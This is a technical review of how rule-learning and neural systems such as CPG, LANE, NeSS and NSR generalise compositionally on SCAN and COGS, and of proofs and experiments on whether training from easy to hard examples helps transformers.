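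A substitution module works on logical formulas with empty slots. COGS represents "Emma ate the bread" as

bread(3), eat.agent(1, Emma), eat.theme(1, 3)

The numbers are word positions counted from 0, so 1 stands for the eating and 3 for the bread. The agent is the one who eats, and the theme is what is eaten. The dictionary entry for a verb like "ate" is y.agent(y, y) y.theme(y, y), where each y is a slot. Other entries supply objects, such as Emma, to put in the slots. The module for each grammar rule learns which object belongs in which slot.

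### Perfect scores from 14 and 22 examples

CPG trained on short sentences before long ones. It scored 100% on SCAN's Jump and Length splits after training on 14 examples, and 100% on the COGS tests with omitted patterns after training on 22. The full training sets have about 15,000 examples for Jump, 17,000 for Length and 24,000 for COGS. Klinger and colleagues report that Nye and colleagues' rule synthesiser used about 209 examples on Jump and 149 on Length.

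Klinger and colleagues caution that such comparisons are difficult because the methods start with different information. The rule synthesiser needs a meta-grammar but infers SCAN's grammar, while CPG receives that grammar. For COGS, CPG also receives the dictionary, but for SCAN it learns the entries, such as "jump" meaning JUMP and "left" meaning LTURN.

Klinger and colleagues also used the grammar to choose the training examples. They sorted each full training set by length, parsed the sentences in turn and kept only those containing a type of word or phrase that had not yet occurred. The 14 and 22 examples therefore cover every type in the grammar, while a random sample of the same size would probably miss some. The experiment shows how little data CPG needs when someone who knows the grammar picks the examples.

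The SCAN grammar is well suited to copying. It separates "turn" from the other verbs and divides phrases with a direction into six types, each with a fixed number of actions. Phrases like "walk left" have two actions, those like "turn left" have one, and those like "walk around left" have eight. A module that copies items by position can therefore use the same list of positions for every phrase of a type.

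On COGS, CPG's supplied grammar and dictionary already contain some of the generalisations that the benchmark tests. Kim and Linzen designed COGS partly because SCAN covers too little of English grammar to test patterns such as the different ways a verb can arrange its participants. CPG's grammar lists the passive forms of the verbs that appear only in the active voice in COGS's training data, and its dictionary has separate entries for active and passive uses. For a verb like "eat", the entry for a passive with "by" contains a theme and an agent, and the entry for a passive without "by" contains only a theme, so CPG doesn't have to infer these patterns from active sentences.

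The same is true of new words. A noun such as "hedgehog" need not occur in the 22 sentences, since the grammar lists it as a noun and the dictionary gives its meaning. The system still has to learn how to fill the slots for each rule. From "The cake was eaten by Olivia", for instance, it learns that the name after "by" goes in the agent slot. Its perfect score shows that a few examples are enough for this part of the task, and that the learned modules still work when the parser applies the same rule many times in a deeply nested sentence.

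### Repairing a grammar

The grammar has to do more than accept the right sentences. When a COGS run reached an accuracy of only about 0.8, Klinger and colleagues inspected the modules and found that the one for nouns with a location, as in "the ring beside a bed", had learned the wrong slots. They then rewrote that part of the grammar twice.

| Version | Rule for "the ring" | Rule for "the ring beside a bed" | Accuracy |
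|---|---|---|---|
| Original | determiner + noun | determiner + noun + location phrase | about 0.8 |
| After the first change | determiner + noun | simple noun phrase + location phrase | about 0.92 |
| After the second change | determiner + noun | simple noun phrase + preposition + noun phrase | optimal |

In the original grammar, two modules each had to learn how "the" combines with "ring". The first change let the longer phrase reuse the result for "the ring", so CPG had to learn this combination only once. The second change removed the location phrase, "beside a bed", as a separate type. The grammar did not use this type anywhere else, and its module was one more thing for CPG to learn.

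All three versions of the grammar accept the same sentences. The training data and the learning method also stayed the same, so the gain came from the way the grammar divided a phrase into parts. Much of the knowledge behind the perfect COGS score is therefore in those divisions, which the designers chose and then adjusted after watching CPG fail. It is unclear from the paper whether the accuracies of 0.8 and 0.92 are for training or test sentences. If they are test scores, the designers used the test to improve the grammar.

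Because each rule has its own module, Klinger and colleagues could trace the fault to a single rule and resume training from the stage where the problem began, without losing what the other modules had learned. In an ordinary network, the same mistake would be spread over many shared weights. Klinger and colleagues propose automating the repair, so that the system would change a grammar rule when that rule's module performed poorly. In the experiments, a person still had to recognise that "the ring" should be a unit inside "the ring beside a bed".

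## Why rule learners start with short examples

LANE, NeSS and CPG train on short examples before long ones, while NSR takes its examples in no particular order. The difference comes from how each system finds the hidden steps between a command and its actions. To find them, a rule learner has to make a series of discrete choices, and it learns only from the final output whether they were right. An ordinary network doesn't have to find such steps, because backpropagation corrects it on every action in the output.

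The number of possible choices grows exponentially with length. A command of $n$ words has

$$\frac{1}{n}\binom{2n-2}{n-1}$$

binary trees, each of which is a different way to group the words. The number of possible outputs grows even faster.

| Words | Example | Binary trees | Actions in the output | Possible sequences of that many actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | jump and walk | 2 | 2 | 36 |
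| 5 | jump twice and walk twice | 14 | 4 | 1,296 |
| 9 | jump around left thrice and walk around right thrice | 1,430 | 48 | about 2 × 10³⁷ |

A model that guesses at random will soon translate "jump and walk" correctly, but it is very unlikely to get the nine-word command right. To do that, it would have to choose the right tree and translate every phrase in it correctly.

### LANE with and without lessons

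Liu and colleagues divided LANE's training into lessons by the number of words in the command. Each lesson also included the examples from earlier lessons, so that the model would not forget them. When LANE trained on the full training set from the start, it scored 0% on all seven SCAN splits instead of 100%. It showed no sign of converging after several days, whereas a normal run takes about a day.

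The most informative of these 0% scores is on Simple, the random split, which even an ordinary LSTM nearly solves. A model that scores 0% there has not learned the task at all, so the result does not measure how well its rules generalise.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse rewards, saying that an untrained model gets no reward on most examples and so has nothing to learn from. Their formula rarely gives a reward of exactly zero, because an output with even one correct action gets partial credit, but on long commands the credit is too small to be much use. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions. A random output of ten actions gets 1 / (10 + 24 − 1) = 0.03 if it matches one action, and 0.06 if it matches two in a row. The simplicity reward varies much more, but it doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. A wrong trace in which half the steps contain only variables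 gets a bonus of 0.25, several times the credit for a few correct actions.

The full training set contains short commands too, but very few. Of SCAN's 20,910 commands, only 94 have three words or fewer, while 75% have seven or more. A model that trains on all of them in random order therefore sees an easy command less than once in 200 examples. (The Jump split is an exception, since "jump" by itself makes up 10% of its training set, but that command can teach the model only one word.)

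The experiment therefore shows that LANE needs many short commands early in training, but not that the commands have to come strictly in order of length. Liu and colleagues did not try an unordered mixture of easy and hard examples with a larger share of short commands.

### How NeSS searches for traces

NeSS also starts with short commands, but it does not learn from a reward. It searches for a trace that produces the correct output and then trains on that trace as if someone had supplied it. Chen and colleagues divided SCAN into six lessons:

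- Lessons 1 to 4 contain the commands with an input or output length of one, two, three and four.
- Lesson 5 contains longer commands with at most eight actions.
- Lesson 6 contains the rest.

As in LANE, the examples from earlier lessons stay in the training data. Within each lesson, NeSS repeats the following steps:

1. For each example, the controller samples operations according to its current probabilities, and the machine carries them out.
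2. If the machine produces a piece of output that does not occur anywhere in the correct output, NeSS goes back one step and tries a different operation.
3. The search for an example ends when NeSS finds a non-degenerate trace, or after 256 operations. If it has found none by then, it uses the degenerate trace.
4. The controller trains on the traces from the search, which makes their operations more likely next time.

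NeSS moves to the next lesson when the search finds no more non-degenerate traces.

The limit of 256 operations would be far too low for an untrained controller on a long command. The trace for "jump around right" has ten operations, so the limit allows about 25 attempts. With seven operations to choose from at each step, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of that length, though the machine could not carry out many of them. The trace for "jump" has only three operations, so there are 343 possible sequences and the limit allows about 85 attempts. Once the controller has learned short commands, it assigns high probabilities to the operations that longer commands share with them, which leaves far fewer choices to search.

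### When two errors cancel

A search that checks only the output can also find a spurious trace, which reaches the correct output through wrong steps. Chen and colleagues give an example for "walk after jump", whose correct output is JUMP WALK. The table lists the steps and the contents of the top frame after each one.

| Operation | Correct trace | Spurious trace |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | walk | walk |
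| REDUCE | WALK | JUMP |
| SHIFT | WALK, after | JUMP, after |
| PUSH | empty | empty |
| SHIFT | jump | jump |
| REDUCE | JUMP | WALK |
| POP | WALK, after, JUMP | JUMP, after, WALK |
| CONCAT_S | positions (2, 0): JUMP WALK | positions (0, 2): JUMP WALK |
| FINAL | JUMP WALK | JUMP WALK |

The spurious trace swaps the meanings of the two verbs and then fails to reverse their order, so the errors cancel. Step 2 of the search does not reject this trace, because JUMP and WALK both occur in the correct output. A controller trained on it would learn to treat "after" like "and", and would translate "run after look" as RUN LOOK instead of the correct LOOK RUN.

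NeSS reduces this risk by extracting rules from the lessons it has finished. For each step of a learned trace, it records the machine's state (the top two frames, the memory and the next word) and the operation that followed. It keeps separate records for the arguments of REDUCE and the two CONCAT operations. On SCAN, the REDUCE records become eight rules, one each for "run", "jump", "look", "walk", "left", "right", "turn left" and "turn right".

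In later lessons, NeSS applies a recorded rule whenever the machine reaches the same state. It tries other operations only if it finds no trace that fits the rules, so an incorrect rule from an early lesson won't necessarily block the search permanently. By the time NeSS reaches "walk after jump", it has recorded that "walk" means WALK and "jump" means JUMP. With those meanings fixed, the correct output requires positions (2, 0), which is the right rule for "after".

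Short examples must come first because in a one-word command such as "walk", no second error can hide a wrong translation. Chen and colleagues do not report how often spurious traces occurred or what happened without rule extraction, so it is unknown how much rule extraction contributed.

### CPG's stages

CPG is given the grammar, so it has less to search for. It still has to learn what each rule's module does, and a wrong output does not directly show which module caused the error. Klinger and colleagues trained it on SCAN in seven stages, one for each input length from 1 to 7. On COGS they also used seven stages, but each covered a range of lengths, from 2–3 words in the first to 19–21 in the last.

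Each stage begins with a high temperature, a setting $\tau$ that controls how CPG learns from its random choices. If $z_i$ is the learned score for option $i$ and $g_i$ is random noise, the option's weight in the gradient calculation is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 0 after the noise is added. At the starting temperature of 10, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so both affect training. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, which is close to a definite choice. CPG lowers the temperature as its accuracy rises within a stage. When accuracy reaches 100%, it freezes the choices of every module learned in that stage, then resets the temperature for the next stage.

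Accuracy drops when a new stage introduces sentences with unfamiliar rules, but not to zero, because the frozen modules can handle some of the longer sentences without further training. The drops become smaller in later stages, as CPG has more frozen modules to use.

Freezing a module is safe only if the examples in its training stage determine the rule. "Walk after walk" gives WALK WALK whichever "walk" is carried out first, so a module trained on that command alone could reach 100% accuracy and be frozen with the wrong order.

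Most of the stages appear to have been empty in the experiments with 14 and 22 examples. Each example is the shortest available that contains some new type of word or phrase. Every type in the SCAN grammar occurs in some command of three words or fewer, so none of the 14 SCAN examples can be longer than that. The longest of the 22 COGS sentences has eight words. CPG's perfect scores therefore came from three stages on each benchmark. Klinger and colleagues do not report training CPG without stages, and the order may have mattered little because the examples were so few and all short.

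### How NSR manages without lessons

In the first version of their paper, from 2022, Li and colleagues say that NSR needs no special training scheme "like a pre-defined curriculum". The appendix of the published version supports this, since NSR makes 100 passes through each full training set and nothing in the algorithm or the listed settings sorts the examples by length. On HINT, however, Li and colleagues first trained the image network on the handwritten symbols without labels, so not all the modules started untrained.

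NSR can do this because it uses abduction. It works back from the correct answer, so even a badly wrong first attempt can become a labelled example for each module. LANE, by contrast, has to find a good trace by chance before it can reward it.

Abduction also turns long problems into short ones. For example, when NSR repairs a wrong answer to 7 + 4 × 4, it can infer that the multiplication should give 16 and then search for the error among the three symbols of 4 × 4 instead of all five. A curriculum, by contrast, needs a dataset that already contains short problems.

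But NSR can calculate the 16 only if it already has a working program for addition. Until then, its main repair is to set the value at the top of the tree to the correct answer, which is most useful when the expression is a single digit. This suggests that NSR should learn from short expressions first even when nobody sorts them. On HINT, it did learn programs in order of difficulty, starting with the digits, then addition and subtraction, and finally multiplication and division. At the intermediate stage, its program for x × y returned 0 if y was 0 and x otherwise, which is correct only when y is 0 or 1 or x is 0. According to Li and colleagues, NSR could not have learned multiplication and division correctly before addition and subtraction.

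Systems that use abduction can still need a curriculum, because many wrong explanations can fit the same answer. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that are given the rules of a task and only have to learn to recognise the symbols. If the input is images of two two-digit numbers that sum to 86, 87 pairs are possible, from 0 + 86 to 86 + 0, but only one matches the images. The system chooses the pair to which its image network assigns the highest probability. Early in training, that choice is often wrong, and the network then trains on the wrong labels.

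A sequence of $m$ images with $N$ possible symbols has up to $N^m$ explanations, or 10,000 for four digits. Hu and colleagues therefore introduced the rules in phases, each with a few new symbols. With two new digits per phase, they calculate a maximum of 2⁴ = 16 explanations. This assumes that the network already recognises the earlier digits correctly, but a phase can end once the network recognises each of that phase's digits more than 10% of the time, which is chance level. They still report faster, more stable training and higher final accuracy than with earlier abductive methods.

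NSR's task is harder in one respect, because it must also learn the rules. But on SCAN it receives the words directly, so it has no images to misread, and on HINT its image network did not start from scratch. Either difference could explain why NSR did not need phases.

### Separating the lessons from the rules

In these systems, the lessons make the search for rules succeed, and the rules generalise because of their format. The clearest evidence comes from LANE, where Liu and colleagues removed the lessons in one experiment and the use of variables in another. In NSR, rules generalise without lessons.

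| System | Lessons | Rules that apply to any phrase | Simple | Jump | Around Right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANE | yes | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LANE, trained on everything at once | no | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LANE without the Composer's check | yes | no | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| NSR | no | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without replacing phrases with variables, LANE could learn the familiar combinations in the Simple task by training on short commands first, but it could not handle new combinations.

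The evidence from NeSS is less complete, because Chen and colleagues did not test it without lessons. But its failures on the Length split when it had no category predictors fit the same pattern. Its wrong parse of "thrice" agrees with all the training data, so the lessons could have led NeSS to a rule that fit every training example but failed on longer commands.

Chen and colleagues' parsing experiments support the same conclusion. In the main experiment, the networks without a symbolic machine trained on the same short programs as NeSS, a set designed as a curriculum, but failed on longer programs. Chen and colleagues do not say whether these networks also went through the programs in order, so the comparison is better evidence about short examples than about their order.

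## What theory proves about training from easy to hard

Two theoretical results show that easy problems can also greatly help networks without built-in rules, which do not have to search for hidden steps. One is about transformers that compose permutations, and the other is about models that track the state of a long computation.

### Composing permutations

A permutation of N items sends each item to one of the N items, and no two items to the same one. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task with 2k permutations. Half of them, π₁ to π_k, are hidden and stay the same in every example. The other half, σ₁ to σ_k, come with the input and change at random from one example to the next. The input also includes a starting item x, and the answer is

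$$f_\pi(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x),$$

which applies the permutations from right to left. Each pair of a hidden and a given permutation makes one round.

The hidden permutations stand for background knowledge and the given ones for facts in a prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt with two facts, that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, followed by a question about which day John plays. Answering it also requires the background knowledge that a quarterback plays football.

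A small case with N = 3 and k = 2 can be worked by hand:

| Permutation | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₁ (given) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| σ₂ (given) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Starting from item 1, π₁ leads to 2, σ₁ to 1, π₂ to 3 and σ₂ to 2, so the answer is 2. The training example contains σ₁, σ₂, the start and the answer, but none of the items in between. Three items have six permutations, so there are only 36 possible pairs of hidden permutations, and a learner could try them all. With N = 10 and k = 16, there are about 10¹⁰⁵ possibilities.

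### Why a few layers are enough

The obvious method takes 2k sequential steps. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂(k) + 1 layers can compute the answer exactly, because it can work on every part of the chain at once. The input has one position for each round i and item j, and that position holds σᵢ(j). Attention lets each position copy information from another.

In the small case, k = 2, so the transformer needs two layers:

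1. In the first layer, position (i, j) copies from position (i, πᵢ(j)), so it now holds the result of a whole round. Position (1, 1) copies from (1, 2) and gets 1. Position (2, 1) copies from (2, 3) and gets 2.
2. In the second layer, each position uses its result to find where the chain continues. Position (1, 1) holds 1, so it copies from position (2, 1) and gets 2, the correct answer.

Only the first layer contains the hidden permutations. Each later layer joins two stretches of equal length, so successive layers cover 1, 2, 4 and then 8 rounds. Sixteen rounds take five layers, and 1,024 take eleven. The proof assumes k is a power of two.

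### Why hard examples alone are not enough

The right weights exist, but training still has to find them. Suppose a learner has a candidate for each hidden permutation, and candidate i agrees with πᵢ on mᵢ of the N items. A formula that Wang and colleagues derive gives the share of random inputs on which the learner's answer is correct:

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m_i - 1}{N-1}.$$

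The first term is chance accuracy. Each factor in the product is 1 if the candidate is completely right, and 0 if it agrees on exactly one item, the average number for a random permutation. A learner with seven of eight permutations right would therefore do no better than chance if the eighth agreed on exactly one item.

Knowing part of every permutation doesn't help much either. The following accuracies are for a learner that has 5 of 10 items right in each hidden permutation.

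| Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 10.1% |
| 16 | 10.0002% |

A learner with half the required knowledge can solve half of the one-round problems, so it can improve gradually. With the same knowledge, it does almost no better on sixteen-round problems than a learner that knows nothing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem using the statistical-query model, a standard way to analyse learning algorithms. In this model, a learner chooses a quantity and receives its average over all possible examples, which may be off by up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this model, because each update uses an average over examples. An average over n examples is typically accurate to about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples.

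The theorem states that a learner that trains only on k-round problems needs at least

$$N^{\Omega(k)}$$

queries, or else a tolerance of at most $N^{-\Omega(k)}$. The symbol Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. Either the computing time or the number of examples must therefore grow exponentially with k, and doubling k squares the bound. The proof constructs a huge set of candidate functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another. For any query, an answer of zero is accurate enough for nearly all of them, so each query rules out only a few.

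Ignoring logarithmic factors, about Nk examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, but a statistical-query learner cannot extract it efficiently.

Wang and colleagues describe the link to real training as heuristic, because errors in the statistical-query model can be adversarial, while errors from sampling are random. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that stochastic gradient descent is equal in power to statistical-query learning when it uses large batches or low-precision gradients. Outside those conditions, the theorem strongly suggests, but does not prove, that gradient descent will struggle.

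### What the easier examples change

The exponential requirement no longer applies when the training data also include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds. Wang and colleagues first prove this for a curriculum with one stage for each length. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about k⁴N⁶ input sequences per stage are enough. Doubling k then multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of squaring it.

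In a one-round problem, the answer is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)), which already appears in the input at position (i, πᵢ(j)). The given permutations vary randomly across examples, so every other position holds the answer at most by chance. Averaged over many examples, the gradient therefore strengthens attention to the right position, and the first layer learns the hidden permutation.

Once the first layer works, two-round problems become as easy as one-round problems. The query position already holds the result of its first round, and the position where the chain continues holds the answer. For each new length, the network has to learn only one more connection. Without the first layer, all the positions where the chain might continue look equally good on average, so the training signals cancel.

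Wang and colleagues then prove the same guarantee for an easy-to-hard mixture, in which the network trains on all lengths together from the start. The required number of sequences grows at the same rate. Nobody has to decide when to move to the next stage, because the network's structure determines the order of learning. Until a layer has learned something, its output contains no useful signal, and the gradient for the layers after it is close to zero. The layers therefore learn in order, starting with the first.

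The theorems thus support including easy examples much more strongly than they support presenting them first. The model still learns easy problems before hard ones, even when the training data mixes them from the start. This fits with LANE's failure on the full SCAN training set, where short commands were rare. The mixture used by Wang and colleagues instead gives every length an equal share, so with k = 16 a fifth of the problems have just one round.

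Small experiments are consistent with the proofs. Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer, without the simplifications used in the proofs, on four-round problems, either alone or mixed with one- and two-round problems. The transformer learned the four-round task from the mixture, which had 100,000 examples in all, but not from four-round problems alone.

The guarantee covers every possible input up to k rounds. With N = 5 and k = 16, there are about 2 × 10³³ possible sets of given permutations, so almost every test input is a new combination of familiar parts. Handling these combinations is a form of systematicity but not productivity, because the training data includes problems of the longest length.

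The proofs also simplify the network. Wang and colleagues fix in advance the weights that determine what a position copies, and train those that determine where it copies from. The fixed weights match the doubling solution but contain no information about the hidden permutations. If these weights started at zero and had to be learned, their average gradient would vanish. The network also has a separate output layer for each number of rounds.

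### Related proofs about order

A result for reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point. The transformer must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and it earns a reward only if the answer is correct. Problems are easy when the starting point is near the end of its chain.

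If enough training problems are easy, the transformer learns in polynomial time to follow the chain link by link, even if the easy problems do not come first. The learned method also works from starting points further away than any in training. If the share of easy problems vanishes, even exponentially long training leaves the transformer's behaviour almost unchanged.

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies training pretrained models in ordered stages. Stages help only if together they need fewer examples than learning the final task directly. Suppose a solution has six steps with ten equally likely options each. A model attempting the whole solution gets it right about once in a million attempts. If each stage adds one step to those already learned, the model needs about ten attempts per stage, or about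 60 in total.

This saving is relative to training on the final task alone, not to training on an unordered mixture. Bu and colleagues describe the result of Ran-Milo and colleagues, which does not require ordered training, as an instance of their own theory.

Training order could still help on other tasks. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), adding rules one at a time worked where joint training failed. However, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage of easy-to-hard order over random order for language models.

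### Splitting a long computation

The second main result is about semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a set of states S, an input alphabet Σ and a transition function π* that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

$$s_t = \pi^*(s_{t-1}, w_t).$$

A running total that keeps only its last digit is a simple example. If the state is 7 and the inputs are 5, 9 and 4, the states that follow are 2, 1 and 5. The learner must predict the state after T steps without knowing that the transition function is addition.

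Giapitzakis and colleagues describe the permutation task as a restricted semiautomaton whose transitions change at every step. They also prove that some ordinary semiautomata are hard for statistical-query learners that receive only random inputs and final states. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, avoid this obstacle by letting the learner query the state after any number of steps. Each answer counts as one label.

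In the worst case, labelling every state in each training example takes a number of labels proportional to T, and so does labelling only the final states. Learning a single step and repeating it T times doesn't help by itself, because errors accumulate. To keep the total error below 1/4, this argument requires a single-step error of at most 1/(4T), and reaching that accuracy again takes a number of examples proportional to T.

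Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the cost by combining composition with boosting, which trains several weak models in turn, each concentrating on cases that the earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a vote. Their learner works as follows:

1. It splits a long problem into L shorter ones by asking for the state at each boundary. The state at the end of one piece is the start of the next.
2. It checks the pieces against the models trained so far and selects at most one, favouring pieces that those models get wrong.
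3. It trains a new model on the selected pieces, repeats the process several times and combines the models by vote.
4. It composes the result by running the combined model on the first piece, using the predicted state as the start of the second piece, and so on.

To train the models in step 3, the learner splits the pieces again in the same way until each has a single step. Boosting makes the short-range models accurate enough to survive composition. One level of splitting reduces the number of labels to the order of √T. Repeated splitting reduces it to

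$$2^{\tilde O(\sqrt{\log T})},$$

where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors in the exponent. This grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

For T = 65,536 (2¹⁶), the learner splits every problem into 16 pieces at each of four levels, so the lengths are 65,536, 4,096, 256, 16 and 1. The table shows how the three rates grow, ignoring constants and hidden factors.

| Order T | Order √T | 2 to the power √(log₂ T) |
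|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 512 | 23 | 8 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 16 |
| 33,554,432 | 5,793 | 32 |

The 16 in the third row leaves out the analysis's factors for the number of levels and the repeated boosting, so it is not a number of labels. Even if every unknown constant were 1, those factors would raise it to 16 × 4 × 4⁴ = 16,384. The theorem is about what happens as T keeps growing, and at this length slightly larger constants would cancel the saving.

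Unlike the lessons in LANE or NeSS, this curriculum has the learner create its own short problems and choose them according to its mistakes, and all the basic training is on single steps. The theorem compares this learner with ones that do not split problems at all, so it does not isolate the effect of presenting short problems first.

### Starting from a model that can solve short blocks

Rajaraman and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning, where the learner isn't given the states but has a starting model and a verifier that checks whether a guessed state is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes solves the full problem. With their method, the starting model only has to succeed with reasonable probability on blocks of a much shorter length B.

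Suppose T is 65,536, B is 256 and the model gets half of its attempts at any block right. It would solve all 256 blocks in a row about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. With the verifier, it can instead guess the end of the first block until a guess is correct, then start the second block from there. That takes two attempts per block on average, or 512 in total. The learner then trains on the blocks and composes the results as before.

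The verifier has to check intermediate states as well as the final answer, and SCAN's training data don't include intermediate checks. The starting model must also have a reasonable chance of solving each possible block, including blocks that begin in unusual states.

### Where language breaks the assumptions

The semiautomaton results assume a fixed input alphabet and the same transition function at every step. They also assume that each step has exactly one outcome and that the current state summarises everything relevant about the past. SCAN could meet these conditions because it has a fixed vocabulary, fixed rules and one correct output per command, but its commands are far too short for the savings to matter.

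Natural language doesn't have a fixed list of words, because a speaker can invent a word and define it in the same conversation. A model that reads letters instead of words keeps a fixed alphabet, but its state must store the new definition. A familiar word that changes meaning causes a similar problem, unless the state records which meaning applies.

Language also violates the assumption of a single outcome. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, and most sentences have many acceptable continuations. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the part of their argument about how errors add up under composition extends to random transitions, given a suitable measure of error. They leave the full learning problem open.

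The summary of the past is probably the hardest condition to meet. A pronoun can refer to someone mentioned many pages earlier, so the last few words are often not enough. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption would be severe for single tokens, and allow a state to contain a whole block of text. But larger states increase their bound for ordinary next-token training, which includes a factor of log |S|, where |S| is the number of possible states. If the state had to store the entire text so far, this factor would grow in proportion to the text's length and cancel the saving.

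The model that learns is also restricted to using only the current state and the next symbol, which excludes a standard transformer because it can attend to its whole input.

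## Experiments on training order in networks without built-in rules

Some experiments on language models, like the proofs, give little reason to present easy examples before hard ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* compares five training orders on synthetic reasoning problems whose difficulty can be measured exactly.

| Task | What the model has to do | Difficulty | Training levels | Harder test levels |
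|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDepth | Follow a chain of facts, such as "Joshua has 5 meters more than Alex" | Inference steps | 1–5 | 6–18 |
| PartWhole | Add up what several people own | Quantities to add | 2–10 | 11–19 |
| Knights and knaves | Work out who always lies from what the characters say | Characters | 3–6 | 7–10 |

The six models came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families and had 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained them either by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning, in which a model received most of its reward for a correct final answer. Their main reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like LANE's training, it compares each attempt's reward with the average of several attempts at the same problem.

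The baseline drew problems at random from all the training levels. Two schedules went from easy to hard, either one level at a time or by gradually adding levels, and two did the reverse. All five schedules used the same number of training updates. The table shows accuracy on the hardest test levels before training and after GRPO training with problems in random order or one level at a time.

| Model | Test problems | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
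|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | PartWhole, 16–19 quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | PartWhole, 16–19 quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |

With 128 test problems per level, gaps of one or two points are within sampling error. Training made a large difference, but training order did not. Order had no consistent effect in supervised fine-tuning either, which sometimes made models worse on the harder levels of PartWhole and knights and knaves. The study compares accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget, so models trained with a curriculum could still have learned faster early on.

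In a smaller experiment, a curriculum did worse than random order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model of 107 million parameters from scratch, so they knew all of its training data. Its problems were stories in which objects change hands. A problem was harder when more events affected the object in question or when the story contained more distracting people and events. After pretraining the model on simple stories, they trained it with GRPO on 220,000 tasks, either in random order or in three or six blocks from easy to hard. Random order did best and six blocks did worst, both for following events forward and for inferring a missing event.

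Zhu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since training on a new block can overwrite what the model learned from an earlier one. Their schedules dropped the easier blocks, whereas LANE and NeSS keep examples from earlier lessons. But forgetting cannot fully explain the null result in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, where the schedule that kept the easy levels did no better. Zhu and colleagues also ran each training recipe only once, so small differences between recipes are unreliable.

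### Chains of growing length

Other researchers found large gains from lengthening problems during training. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked primary-school word problems so that each answer was used in the next problem. In one example, a babysitter's earnings of $10, multiplied by ten, become the price of a wallet in the second problem. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, received a reward only for the final answer. Training lasted 200 steps at each length, from one problem to five. The other training methods in the table used the same amount of computation.

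| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Short to long | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum also helped slightly with productivity. On chains of eight problems, the model scored 2.2%, while the others scored 0%.

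The model trained in random order did much worse on chains of two than the untrained model, although its training included such chains. The training evidently damaged an ability the model already had, so the gap may partly reflect an unstable run or unsuitable settings.

The model trained from short to long also improved on harder material. For example, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. But Motwani and colleagues do not give a score for random order in that comparison, so it is stronger evidence for training on linked problems than for ordering them by length.

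*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 12,000 harder mathematics problems, but for a different reason. During ordinary training, Qwen3-4B soon solved most of the problems on every attempt. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing when all attempts earn the same reward. Late in training, only about 3,000 problems were still useful. Linking two problems made them hard enough for the model to learn from again.

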